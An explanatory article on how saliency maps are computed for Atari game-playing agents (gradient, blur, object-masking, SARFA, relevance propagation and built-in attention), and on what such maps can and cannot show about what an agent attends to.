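# How reliably saliency maps show what Atari agents attend to

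## What would it mean for an Atari agent to attend to something?

An Atari agent is a neural network that learns to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It takes the screen image as input and outputs joystick actions. It learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, here the change in the game's score. To understand why an agent plays as it does, researchers often compute a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each part of the screen by its estimated importance to the network's output. If the map is bright over the ball, they may say that the agent "is attending to the ball".

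Claims about what game-playing agents focus on are common. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that used saliency maps to explain such agents, and every claim they collected took the salient areas as a proxy for the agent's focus. Researchers still study Atari agents this way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency as having been mainly an exploratory tool in reinforcement learning, and aims to make it systematic. But "focus" and "attend" describe what people do with their eyes. An Atari network processes every pixel at every step, so it is not obvious what these words could mean for it.

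### From screen to joystick

An emulator, a program that imitates the console, stores the game's state in 128 bytes of memory, including the score and the positions of the ball and paddles. It draws the picture from that state. The agent can't read this memory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which received only the video, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions. The network therefore has to get any information about the ball from the pixels.

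A full Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They then stacked the last four processed frames into one input, because a single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction. Four frames in a row, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, make movement visible to the network. Agents usually hold each action for four frames before choosing again, so at 60 frames a second a stack covers about a fifth of a second of play. The ball therefore appears in the input four times, usually in four slightly different places.

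This stack enters a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture that each respond to a local pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the layers of the version that became standard: 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3, then 512 units that each combine the whole output of the previous layer, then the output layer. By the last layer of filters, the picture has shrunk to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell draws on a patch of the input 36 pixels wide. A Pong ball is a pixel or two across in the input, so any cell whose patch includes the ball also draws on the area around it.

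What comes out depends on the design. Write the future reward from time $t$ as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. In the definitions that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the value $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ there. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action. A DQN returns one Q-value per action, six of them in Pong, and the agent takes the action with the largest. The alternative comes from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose network has one output for the policy and another for the value, with all the earlier layers in common. The policy output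 starts as raw scores, the logits $z_a$, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Four training methods recur in work on Atari agents. DQN learns Q-values from random samples of stored past play. A2C learns a policy and a value function from several copies of the game at once. As OpenAI describes it, A2C waits for every copy to finish its segment of play, then averages over them in one update. PPO (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*) makes several passes over each batch of play and removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value during those passes. In IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018, *IMPALA*), many actors send their play to a central learner, which corrects for the actors' slightly out-of-date policies.

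The most important thing to specify for a saliency map is which of the network's outputs it explains. In Pong, a ball on its way past the opponent may matter a lot to the value, because the agent is about to score, but very little to the policy, because no action can change the outcome.

### Three games, and what a high score proves

Pong, Breakout and Amidar come up often in this debate. In Pong, the agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left one, according to the *Pong* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard Atari software. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past its opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle.

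In Breakout, the player has five lives and uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, each worth points according to its colour. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page also mentions the trick that made the game famous among researchers, in which the player breaks a tunnel through the wall and the ball then destroys bricks from behind on its own.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks a grid of passages, avoids enemies, and earns points for each new stretch and a bonus for each completed box. According to the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page, the enemies turn into chickens at one point in the game, and the player can catch them for extra points.

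Winning at Pong does not prove that an agent uses the ball. The original games are deterministic, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page warns that an agent can reach top scores by memorising a good sequence of actions while ignoring the screen. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. This makes pure memorisation a poor strategy, but a high score still does not show which of the many things on the screen the agent relies on.

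The agent's task also does not have to match the player's. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 during training so that one learning rate would suit all games. A Breakout brick of any colour therefore earns the agent the same reward, and a person who says the agent targets certain bricks because they score more points is wrongly assuming that it was trained on the game's own scoring.

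### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent attends to the ball" can express at least three claims. They differ in what would show them to be false.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | On this frame, a small change to the ball's pixels changes the network's output | The output stays the same when those pixels change |
| Causal influence | A change in the ball's position, with the rest of the game held fixed, changes what the agent does | The agent does the same thing wherever the ball is |
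| Object representation | The agent represents the ball as an object and acts for the sake of it, for instance to return it | A cruder cue accounts for everything the agent does |

One frame of Pong is enough to distinguish them. The ball is in mid-court, rising towards the agent's side. The opponent's paddle is near the top of the screen, and the agent is about to move its own paddle up. If the logits for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of "up" is 73 per cent. If blurring the ball lowers the logit for "up" to 1.4, that probability falls to 60 per cent. The output is locally sensitive to the ball's pixels, and a saliency map of this frame would have a bright spot there.

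This network's output might still not depend on where the ball is. For example, one of its filters could respond to a small bright speck anywhere on the court and add 0.6 to the "up" logit whenever one appears, while the choice between up and down depends on the opponent's paddle. Blurring the ball would remove the speck and shift the logits. Moving the ball to the bottom of the court, with both paddles left in place, would change nothing, because the speck would still be there. The logits would be locally sensitive to the ball's pixels even though the ball's position had no causal influence on them. This example has some basis in practice, since researchers have found trained Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle.

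The same mismatch can also arise because a court with a smudge in place of the ball would never appear in the game. Atrey and colleagues point out that the function a network has learned may not be well defined on such images. A jump in the output may then be a reaction to the strange image, unrelated to how the network handles balls in ordinary play.

A different network, given the same frame, might add up the brightness in a strip of screen in front of its paddle, separately for the parts above and below the paddle, and move towards the brighter part. Moving the ball from the top of the strip to the bottom would make the paddle go down instead of up, so the ball's position has a causal influence on behaviour. But nothing in this network identifies a ball. The paddle would move towards a stray bright speck just as well, and it would move away from a black ball on a white court.

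One can object that this is too strict. In unmodified Pong, the ball is the only small bright thing that crosses the strip, so a network that tracks brightness also tracks the ball, and perhaps that is all "representing the ball" should mean for so simple a machine. The objection has some force, because saying that the network tracks brightness and saying that it tracks the ball lead to the same predictions about play as long as the game is unchanged. The predictions differ when someone recolours the ball or adds a decoy, and a person who says the agent "knows where the ball is" normally expects it to cope with such changes. Atrey and colleagues make the related point that the concepts an agent forms may differ a good deal from the ones the game's designers built in.

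Looking inside the network does not quickly settle what the agent attends to either. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the ball's position from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the position can be decoded from that layer, but not that the network represents it there, let alone uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and it also applies to Atari agents.

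### The barometer and the storm

Three terms from the study of causes help describe these differences, and a barometer illustrates all of them. A barometer's needle reliably falls before a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both. A correlation that comes from a common cause is called confounding.

To find out whether a barometer's needle affects storms, someone can intervene by turning it by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry describes the ideal intervention as a "surgical" change, one that could affect the storm only by way of the needle. Turning the needle by hand isn't enough to meet this requirement. If an experimenter checks the air pressure first and turns the needle down on low-pressure days, storms will still follow low readings, and the experimenter learns nothing about whether the needle matters.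 If the experimenter sets the needle by rolling a die instead, the correlation with storms will disappear.

A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. Yesterday the barometer needle fell and a storm came, but the storm would still have come if someone had held the needle up.

Suppose a Pong agent follows the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball too, so the two paddles rise and fall together, and the opponent's paddle moves with the agent's without causing its moves. An agent that followed the opponent's paddle instead would look much the same in ordinary play, and hours of watching may not be enough to tell the two agents apart. We could tell them apart by placing the opponent's paddle at random while the ball stays on its course.

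Computing a saliency map often involves an intervention as well, but on the picture rather than the game's state, and the two are easy to confuse. Atrey and colleagues describe a chain in which the game's state produces pixels, the network turns pixels into logits, the logits select an action, and many actions in a row make up the behaviour that people want to explain. A pixel perturbation, such as a blur over the ball, changes only the picture. The ball stays where it was in the emulator's memory, and the next frame shows it again. A game intervention changes the ball's coordinates in the game's state, and the game then draws a picture consistent with them.

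Moving the ball to test the agent takes care because the network receives four frames at a time. If the ball jumps across the court, the three earlier frames still show its old position, so it appears to move at an impossible speed. To change little besides the ball's position, the experimenter has to let the game run for a few steps or rebuild the earlier frames. Unlike people who study the weather, Atari researchers can restore a saved game to the same moment and run it twice, once with the ball moved, which comes close to answering a counterfactual question directly. For language models, Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

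Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to say which manipulations a claim is about before they offer evidence for it. "The agent attends to the ball" could be any of three claims, each involving different manipulations. Local sensitivity is about changes to pixels, causal influence is about changes to the game, and object representation requires many changes to the game, including ones the agent never met in training. A saliency map is a measurement on the pixels of single frames, but people usually want to use it to draw conclusions about tunnels, balls and enemies, and about what the agent is trying to do. Which of the three claims can a saliency map support?

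## How is a saliency map of an Atari agent computed?

The conclusions a saliency map can support depend on how it was computed. Every method takes a trained network with fixed weights, one input (usually the stack of four frames) and one output of the network to explain. It assigns a number to each pixel, patch or object, and these numbers are then drawn as colour over the screen.

There are three main ways to compute a saliency map: differentiate the network's output with respect to the pixels, change part of the picture and run the network again, or split the output into shares and trace them back through the layers. Researchers still use all three on Atari agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes its main results from layer-wise relevance propagation, an example of the third method, and repeats the key ones by differentiating and by blurring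 parts of the picture.

### Differentiating the output

Early work on Atari agents mostly used the Jacobian, the collection of derivatives of a network's output with respect to each of its inputs. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed it for a variant of DQN that splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream estimates the value of the state. The other estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the state's value:

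$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The network combines the two streams into Q-values, but each stream can have its own map. For an input of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, the map contains 28,224 derivatives. Each gives the rate at which the output would change if one pixel in one frame became slightly brighter. Wang and colleagues took the absolute values:

$$S_V = \left|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\right| \qquad\qquad S_A = \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s,\hat a)\right|$$

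where $\hat a$ is the action with the largest advantage. The calculation is cheap, because one backward pass through the network, of the kind that training uses anyway, gives all the derivatives at once.

In the racing game Enduro, for example, the value map was bright along the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear, and over the score. The advantage map was almost dark when the road ahead was clear, and bright when a car was directly in front. This makes sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road.

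However, a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose an output rises with the ball's brightness until the ball reaches half its maximum brightness, then stays flat. At full brightness the derivative is zero, so the map is dark over the ball, even though erasing the ball would sharply lower the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such maps, lists this problem, known as saturation, among the basic weaknesses of gradient maps. The derivative can also be large where the screen is empty. If a network has a filter for small bright specks, brightening a pixel of empty court may change the output because it starts to create a speck there.

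Taking absolute values also loses the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. The maps tend to look noisy, and a common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories* uses 20 copies. The averaged map is smoother, but it shows the network's average response around the frame, including its response to noise that the game never produces.

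### Blurring one patch at a time

Because Jacobian maps were poor, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) developed a method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that became a standard reference point. Their agents take one frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time, use a memory layer (an LSTM) to carry over information from earlier frames, and output a policy and a value.

The method blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how far the output has moved. If $I_t$ is the frame and $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, the perturbed frame is

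$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a round spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$ that fades out following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Inside the spot the blurred copy shows, and outside it the original does. The policy's score for that location is half the squared change in the logits, and the value has a score of its own:

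$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2 \qquad\qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

Here $z'_a$ and $V'$ are the outputs for the perturbed frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 by 80 frame. They then enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen and drew the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

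The Pong frame from the previous section, with logits of 2.0 for up, 0.5 for stay and 0.1 for down, shows what the score measures. Say that blurring the ball changes the logits to 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The changes are −0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.26$$

and the probability of "up" falls from 73 to 53 per cent. Now say that blurring some other patch, perhaps the one over the score display, raises all three logits by 1. The score is

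$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5$$

This is nearly six times as high, so the patch over the score display would be far brighter than the ball. But the policy has not changed, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. The probability of "up" is still 73 per cent, and shifting all the logits by the same amount does not affect how an agent of this type plays.

Greydanus and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities because the maps came out sharper, but sharpness is not evidence that a map shows what matters to the choice of action. A better reason is that when an agent is almost certain of its action, a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. If the logits go from 10, 0 and 0 to 7, 0 and 0, the probability of the first action only falls from 99.99 to 99.8 per cent. A map made from probabilities would be dark almost everywhere on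 such frames.

A blur map can miss information that the agent uses. Blurring an evenly coloured area doesn't change it, so the inside of a large plain object or a stretch of empty court always scores zero. An agent might well rely on a corridor being empty, but the map can't show this. The method also blurs only one patch at a time. If the ball and the opponent's paddle each give the network enough information to choose "up", blurring either one alone may change the output very little, making both look unimportant.

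### Masking whole objects

People think about games in terms of ghosts and pellets, and a patch of pixels may contain half of one and a bit of the other. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore scored whole objects. Their program first finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small stored picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for places where the two agree. It then paints over one object in the background colour, which gives a new input $s_O$, and compares the Q-values of the action that the agent chose:

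$$w_O = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s_O,\hat a)$$

Unlike the blur score, $w_O$ keeps its sign. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value, which makes $w_O$ positive, and "bad" if removing it raises the Q-value. Computing $w_O$ takes only two runs of the network per object.

An object map requires a person to decide in advance what counts as an object. Anything without a template gets no score, including the walls of a maze, the gaps between enemies and any incidental visual detail that the network exploits. If an agent relies on a flicker in the corner of the screen, an object map will still divide the credit among ghosts and pellets.

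The sign of an object's score can also mislead. For example, a Ms. Pac-Man agent might have Q-values of 12 for going right and 11 for going left, and painting over a ghost might raise them to 15 and 14. The ghost's score is then −3, and the map shows it as strongly "bad". This fairly describes how the ghost affects the agent's expected future reward, but it doesn't explain why the agent went right, because the agent prefers right to left by 1 with or without the ghost.

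### Good states and good actions

The ghost example illustrates a general confusion between the value of a state and the preference for an action. A Q-value is the sum of the state's value, which is the same for every action, and the amount the particular action adds or subtracts. In many Atari games, the state's value is much the larger part. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best action and the second best was about 0.04.

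With those figures, a patch that shifts every Q-value by 1 per cent of the state value changes each by 0.15. That is nearly four times the gap that decides the agent's move, so a map of the Q-value will be bright over the patch even though the move stays the same. The score display is a likely place for this, because it shows how the game is going but is usually no help in deciding where to steer.

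The value is the right quantity to map for explaining why an agent expects to do well, and the differences between actions are right for explaining why it turned left. Greydanus and colleagues made separate maps for the policy and the value, and Wang and colleagues did so for the value and the advantage. It is misleading to present a map of a raw Q-value, or of the raw logits, as the explanation of an action.

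### SARFA: comparing probabilities

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with this confusion. In a chess position they use to illustrate it, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it from the board makes every white move worse, so the formulas of Greydanus and of Iyer both mark it as important. SARFA can use any perturbation. For Atari, it uses the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues but makes a different comparison afterwards.

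The first part of the score measures specificity, meaning whether the perturbation affects the chosen action more than the others. SARFA puts the Q-values through a softmax and takes the drop in the chosen action's share:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the perturbed state. If every Q-value rises or falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. That removes the white queen from the chess map and the score display from the Pong example.

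The second part measures relevance. Puri and colleagues did not want to highlight a feature whose removal mainly reshuffles the other actions. SARFA therefore leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares $P_{\text{rem}}$ of the remaining ones, and measures how far these move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

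$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)} \qquad\qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their shares and approaches 0 as they change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table shows the results of three scoring formulas on the same frame of Pong, with the logits used as Q-values in formulas that require Q-values. Before any perturbation, the logits are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and "up" has a probability of 73 per cent.

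| Logits after the perturbation (up, stay, down) | Probability of "up" | Greydanus and colleagues: half the squared change | Iyer and colleagues: drop for "up" | Puri and colleagues: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 0.9, 0.1 | 53% | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 3.0, 1.5, 1.1 | 73% | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 2.5, 0.1 | 36% | 2.0 | 0 | 0.51 |

In the second row, SARFA does what Puri and colleagues intended. In the third row, the perturbation leaves the logit for "up" unchanged but raises the logit for "stay" so much that the most probable action changes. Puri and colleagues say in their chess example that such a feature should not be salient, but here SARFA scores it higher than the ball in the first row. The relevance term $K$ is too weak to prevent this, because with two alternatives that start at 60 and 40 per cent, it cannot fall below about 0.52 however much they change.

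I would call that a flaw in the intention, not the formula, because a ghost that blocks the left-hand corridor is a good reason to go right.

Removing the ghost would raise the Q-value for left and leave the Q-value for right unchanged. The relevance term is designed to suppress features that produce this pattern, but anyone asking why the agent went right rather than left would want to see the ghost on the map.

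SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. With the Seaquest gap of 0.04, the softmax makes the best action only 4 per cent more probable than the runner-up, even though a DQN that always takes the largest Q-value would choose the best action every time. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the ideal Q-values by ten and leave the best actions the same, but it would change the map. SARFA also removes changes shared by all actions' Q-values, so it is unsuitable for showing what the agent's estimate of its prospects depends on. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) never found the in-game score highlighted on their SARFA maps, while the other methods they tested highlighted it regularly.

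### Tracing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, leaves the picture alone. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The network's output counts as a fixed quantity of "relevance", and each unit hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

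$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

where $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. A unit $j$ divides its relevance among its inputs $i$ in proportion to some measure $q_{ij}$ of how much each contributed, and each input adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Conservation does little to determine how relevance is divided among a unit's inputs. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to it. If $q_{ij}$ is the plain contribution, the inputs receive 9, 3 and −6. If $q_{ij}$ counts only positive contributions, they receive 4.5, 1.5 and 0. Both sets add up to 6 but would produce different maps. Bach and colleagues say that a decomposition that obeys the rule need not be unique or meaningful, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can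 satisfy.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applies LRP to DQN agents. The relevance starts as the Q-value of the chosen action, and most layers use the rule that counts only positive contributions. The bottom layer instead divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2$, which do not depend on the pixels. Many Atari games have a black background, and black pixels have a value of zero, so the first rule would never give the background any relevance. *Attention Trajectories* uses the same two rules for Atari.

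In the standard network, each filter in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels. A side effect of the squared-weight rule is that it spreads each filter's relevance over those pixels in the same pattern, whatever they show. The map can still show which filters mattered, and overlapping filters narrow down the location, but its finest detail comes from the weights rather than the position of the ball.

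Counting only positive contributions also has a drawback: an enemy that lowers an action's Q-value by inhibiting some unit gets no relevance for it. The relevance also adds up to the whole Q-value, which brings back the confusion between states and actions. On the Seaquest figures, LRP would divide up a total of about 15, of which the margin over the second-best action makes up less than 0.3 per cent. Finally, LRP scores divide up the output that the network produced. They do not predict what it would output if a pixel were different, so they need a further test before they can be read as measures of sensitivity.

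### Choices that shape the map

Two people can apply the same method to the same frame and get different maps, because each method leaves several decisions open.

The result of a perturbation method depends heavily on what replaces the original pixels. Greydanus and colleagues object to grey squares because they add a new colour and new edges to the picture. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so it looks more like deletion, but painting it over empty background changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey add that black pixels can themselves be features. Blurring is meant to add as little as possible to the picture, and Greydanus and colleagues describe it as making the agent less certain of where the ball is. But it can practically erase a very small object. A bright ball one pixel across keeps less than 2 per cent of its brightness at the centre of their blur. After comparing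 several methods, Huber and colleagues concluded that each map, even one made by blurring, shows sensitivity to one type of perturbation.

Patch size determines which objects a map can separate. The mask used by Greydanus and colleagues has about 61 per cent of its full strength 5 pixels from its centre and 14 per cent at 10 pixels, so when the ball is about to reach the paddle, one spot covers both and the map cannot show which of them changed the output. A smaller patch separates them better but may leave enough of a large object visible for the network to recognise it. Researchers often adjust such settings by hand until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the maps match the network's reasoning. Their own search covered 4,918 combinations of settings.

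A saliency map can also be based on a hidden layer instead of the network's output. *Attention Trajectories* applies the blur method to the last hidden layer and scores each location by how much blurring it changes the activity of the layer's 512 units. Large changes in two units can cancel out when the Q-values are computed, so a location can be bright even though blurring it changes neither the agent's choice of action nor its estimate of future reward.

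Normalisation affects what one can compare. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, the relevance of each pixel is divided by the largest absolute relevance on that frame:

$$R_i \leftarrow \frac{R_i}{\max_j |R_j|}$$

The brightest pixel then always has a magnitude of 1, so a frame whose largest blur score is 0.001 would look as bright as one whose largest score is 1.5. Places within a frame can still be compared, but the map no longer shows how much anything on the frame mattered. Averaging such maps also gives frames where little mattered the same weight as decisive ones.

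Because the agent's input is a stack of four frames, a map of it has four layers, but people usually want to see one picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* adds the four layers together, which loses the information about when a pixel mattered. Adding signed derivatives can also hide that a pixel mattered at all. For example, a network that detects movement may respond positively to a bright pixel in the newest frame and negatively to the same pixel in an older one. Derivatives of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero, while their absolute values add up to 1.

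Perturbation methods differ in how many of the stacked frames they change. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues, which *Attention Trajectories* also uses, blurs only the newest frame. The three older frames still show the ball, and a network could work out from them roughly where it is now. A dark spot over the ball may therefore mean only that the information was available in the older frames. The same ambiguity applies to the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which had a memory instead of a stack. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of that memory by 1 per cent and found that the policy reacted most just before the ball met the paddle. They also noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

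### Frames that the game could never draw

Blurring the ball leaves a smudge that never appears in Pong. If only the newest frame of a stack is changed, the ball also moves across the court in three frames and is missing from the fourth, which is impossible in the game. The network was not trained on such inputs, so a large response to them is hard to interpret.

If a trained Pong agent were given an extra filter that responds only to smudges created by blurring and shifts the logits when it detects one, the agent would play exactly as before, because no smudges appear in the game. Its blur map, however, could look completely different. A difference between two agents' maps therefore need not reflect any difference in how they play.

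Chess is easier in this respect because removing a knight, as Puri and colleagues do, usually leaves a position that could occur in a game and that a chess program can evaluate normally. An Atari picture has no such natural units to remove. Derivatives describe the network at the real frame, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that moving in the direction of the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. LRP uses only the real frame, so it doesn't show what would happen if the frame were different.

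A network's response to blurring part of the screen is a real property of the network, and it may matter to someone worried about a faulty camera or a noisy signal. A blur map is good evidence of this local sensitivity, but only weak evidence that the ball's position causally influences the network's output.

Painting over an object can also produce a picture that does occur in the game but means something else. In Breakout, after the player loses a life, the ball is absent until the player presses the fire button. Erasing the ball in the middle of a rally produces a similar picture, so the logit for "fire" may rise sharply, which would make the map bright where the ball was. That brightness would come from the network's response to a missing ball, and it would appear even if the agent didn't use the ball's position.

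## Are attention maps built into the agent more trustworthy?

Blurring, differentiating and tracing relevance all examine a finished network. Some researchers instead build the agent with a layer that gives each location on the screen a weight during play, and they draw these weights over the frame. Making this built-in attention map doesn't require altering the frame, so the map can't result from the network reacting strangely to an image that could never occur in the game. It also needs no extra computation, because the agent already uses the weights to choose its moves.

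### Queries, keys and values

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained an agent of this kind on 57 Atari games. A convolutional network with a memory layer turns each frame into a 27-by-20 grid of cells. Each cell holds two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The key determines how well the cell matches a search, and the value is the content the agent can read from the cell. Both lists include 64 numbers that encode the cell's position.

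The search terms come from a second recurrent network, an LSTM that carries a summary of play so far. At each step, its previous state produces four queries, each as long as a key. A query $q$ gives the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, with key $k_{ij}$ and value $v_{ij}$, the weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{q \cdot k_{i'j'}}} \qquad\qquad \text{and returns the answer} \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

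Each of the four queries has weights that add up to 1, and drawing them over the frame gives one map per query. The answers to the queries go back into the LSTM, which produces the policy and the value estimate. Because keys include positions, a query can match cells by content (ghosts anywhere on the screen) or by place (whatever is just ahead of the car). The agent's median score was 407 per cent of human level, compared with 285 per cent for a feedforward network without the attention layer.

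*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler layer with no queries or memory. It adds a small module to the standard network after the last layer of filters. The module computes a number $x$ for each cell from the features in and around it, then multiplies the cell's features by $\ln(1+e^x)$. These weights are always positive but need not add up to a fixed total, so every cell can have a high weight at once. The agent played about as well as the ordinary network, scoring 624 points in Breakout against 618. A version with finer cells produced sharper maps but scored only 532.

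Neither layer separates what matters to the choice of action from what matters to the value estimate. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates them by using one mask for the policy and another for the value.

### Trip-wires, tunnels and a fish

Mott and colleagues claim that agents set up "trip-wires". In Space Invaders, where the player's ship shoots at descending aliens, the attention map keeps a bright spot on each side of the ship, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one. In Breakout, attention spreads around the ball, then narrows to a point on its path. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention runs along the corridors ahead of the player. Mott and colleagues describe this as the agent scanning possible routes and choosing safe ones.

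They based these descriptions on maps and videos. A ship that dodges nearby bullets would produce the same videos whether or not the bright spot triggers the dodge. One could test this by setting the weights at the spot to zero and checking whether the ship still dodges. Nikulin and colleagues also relied on watching. When their Breakout map lit up at the end of a finished tunnel, they took this to suggest that the agent sees shooting the ball through the tunnel as a good strategy.

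In one of three more general checks, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where no fish appears in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it and fired. The fish was not in the game's state, so the shot could not destroy it, and the submarine turned back and fired again. This is better evidence of influence on behaviour than a blur gives, because the agent received a normal-looking fish. But an agent without an attention layer might have fired at it too, and they did not repeat the test with the attention weights over the fish removed.

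They also removed every weight below a tenth of the largest one in its map, rescaled the rest and let the agent play on. Its score was 88 per cent of the original in Breakout, 89 in Ms. Pac-Man, 98 in Space Invaders and 116 in Seaquest. The margins of error are 11 to 29 points, so the loss in Breakout could be as much as a fifth, but the agent evidently doesn't depend much on the dark areas.

Finally, they compared the attention maps with blur maps on Ms. Pac-Man. The blur map for the policy was bright close to the player and matched one of the four attention maps. The blur map for the value matched another, which extends further along the corridors. The agreement between two very different methods supports both. But it also weakens the claim about planning, because it suggests that the long-range map mainly affects the agent's estimate of future reward, not its choice of route.

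### What a weight guarantees

The argument for built-in maps is that everything the LSTM receives from the current frame passes through the weighted sums. If a cell has zero weight in all four maps, its value has no effect at that step. Blur and gradient maps don't provide this guarantee. Unlike a blur map, an attention map can also be bright over an empty corridor, so it could show that an agent relies on something being absent.

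But the guarantee applies to cells of the grid, not to the pixels underneath them. In Mott and colleagues' agent, two layers of filters compute each cell from a patch of the screen 20 pixels wide. The memory layer then mixes each cell with its neighbours at every step, so information can travel at least one cell each time. At four frames a step, it could cross the screen in under two seconds. A bright cell in front of the ship may therefore contain information about a bullet in a dark area, so that bullet may still affect the agent's move.

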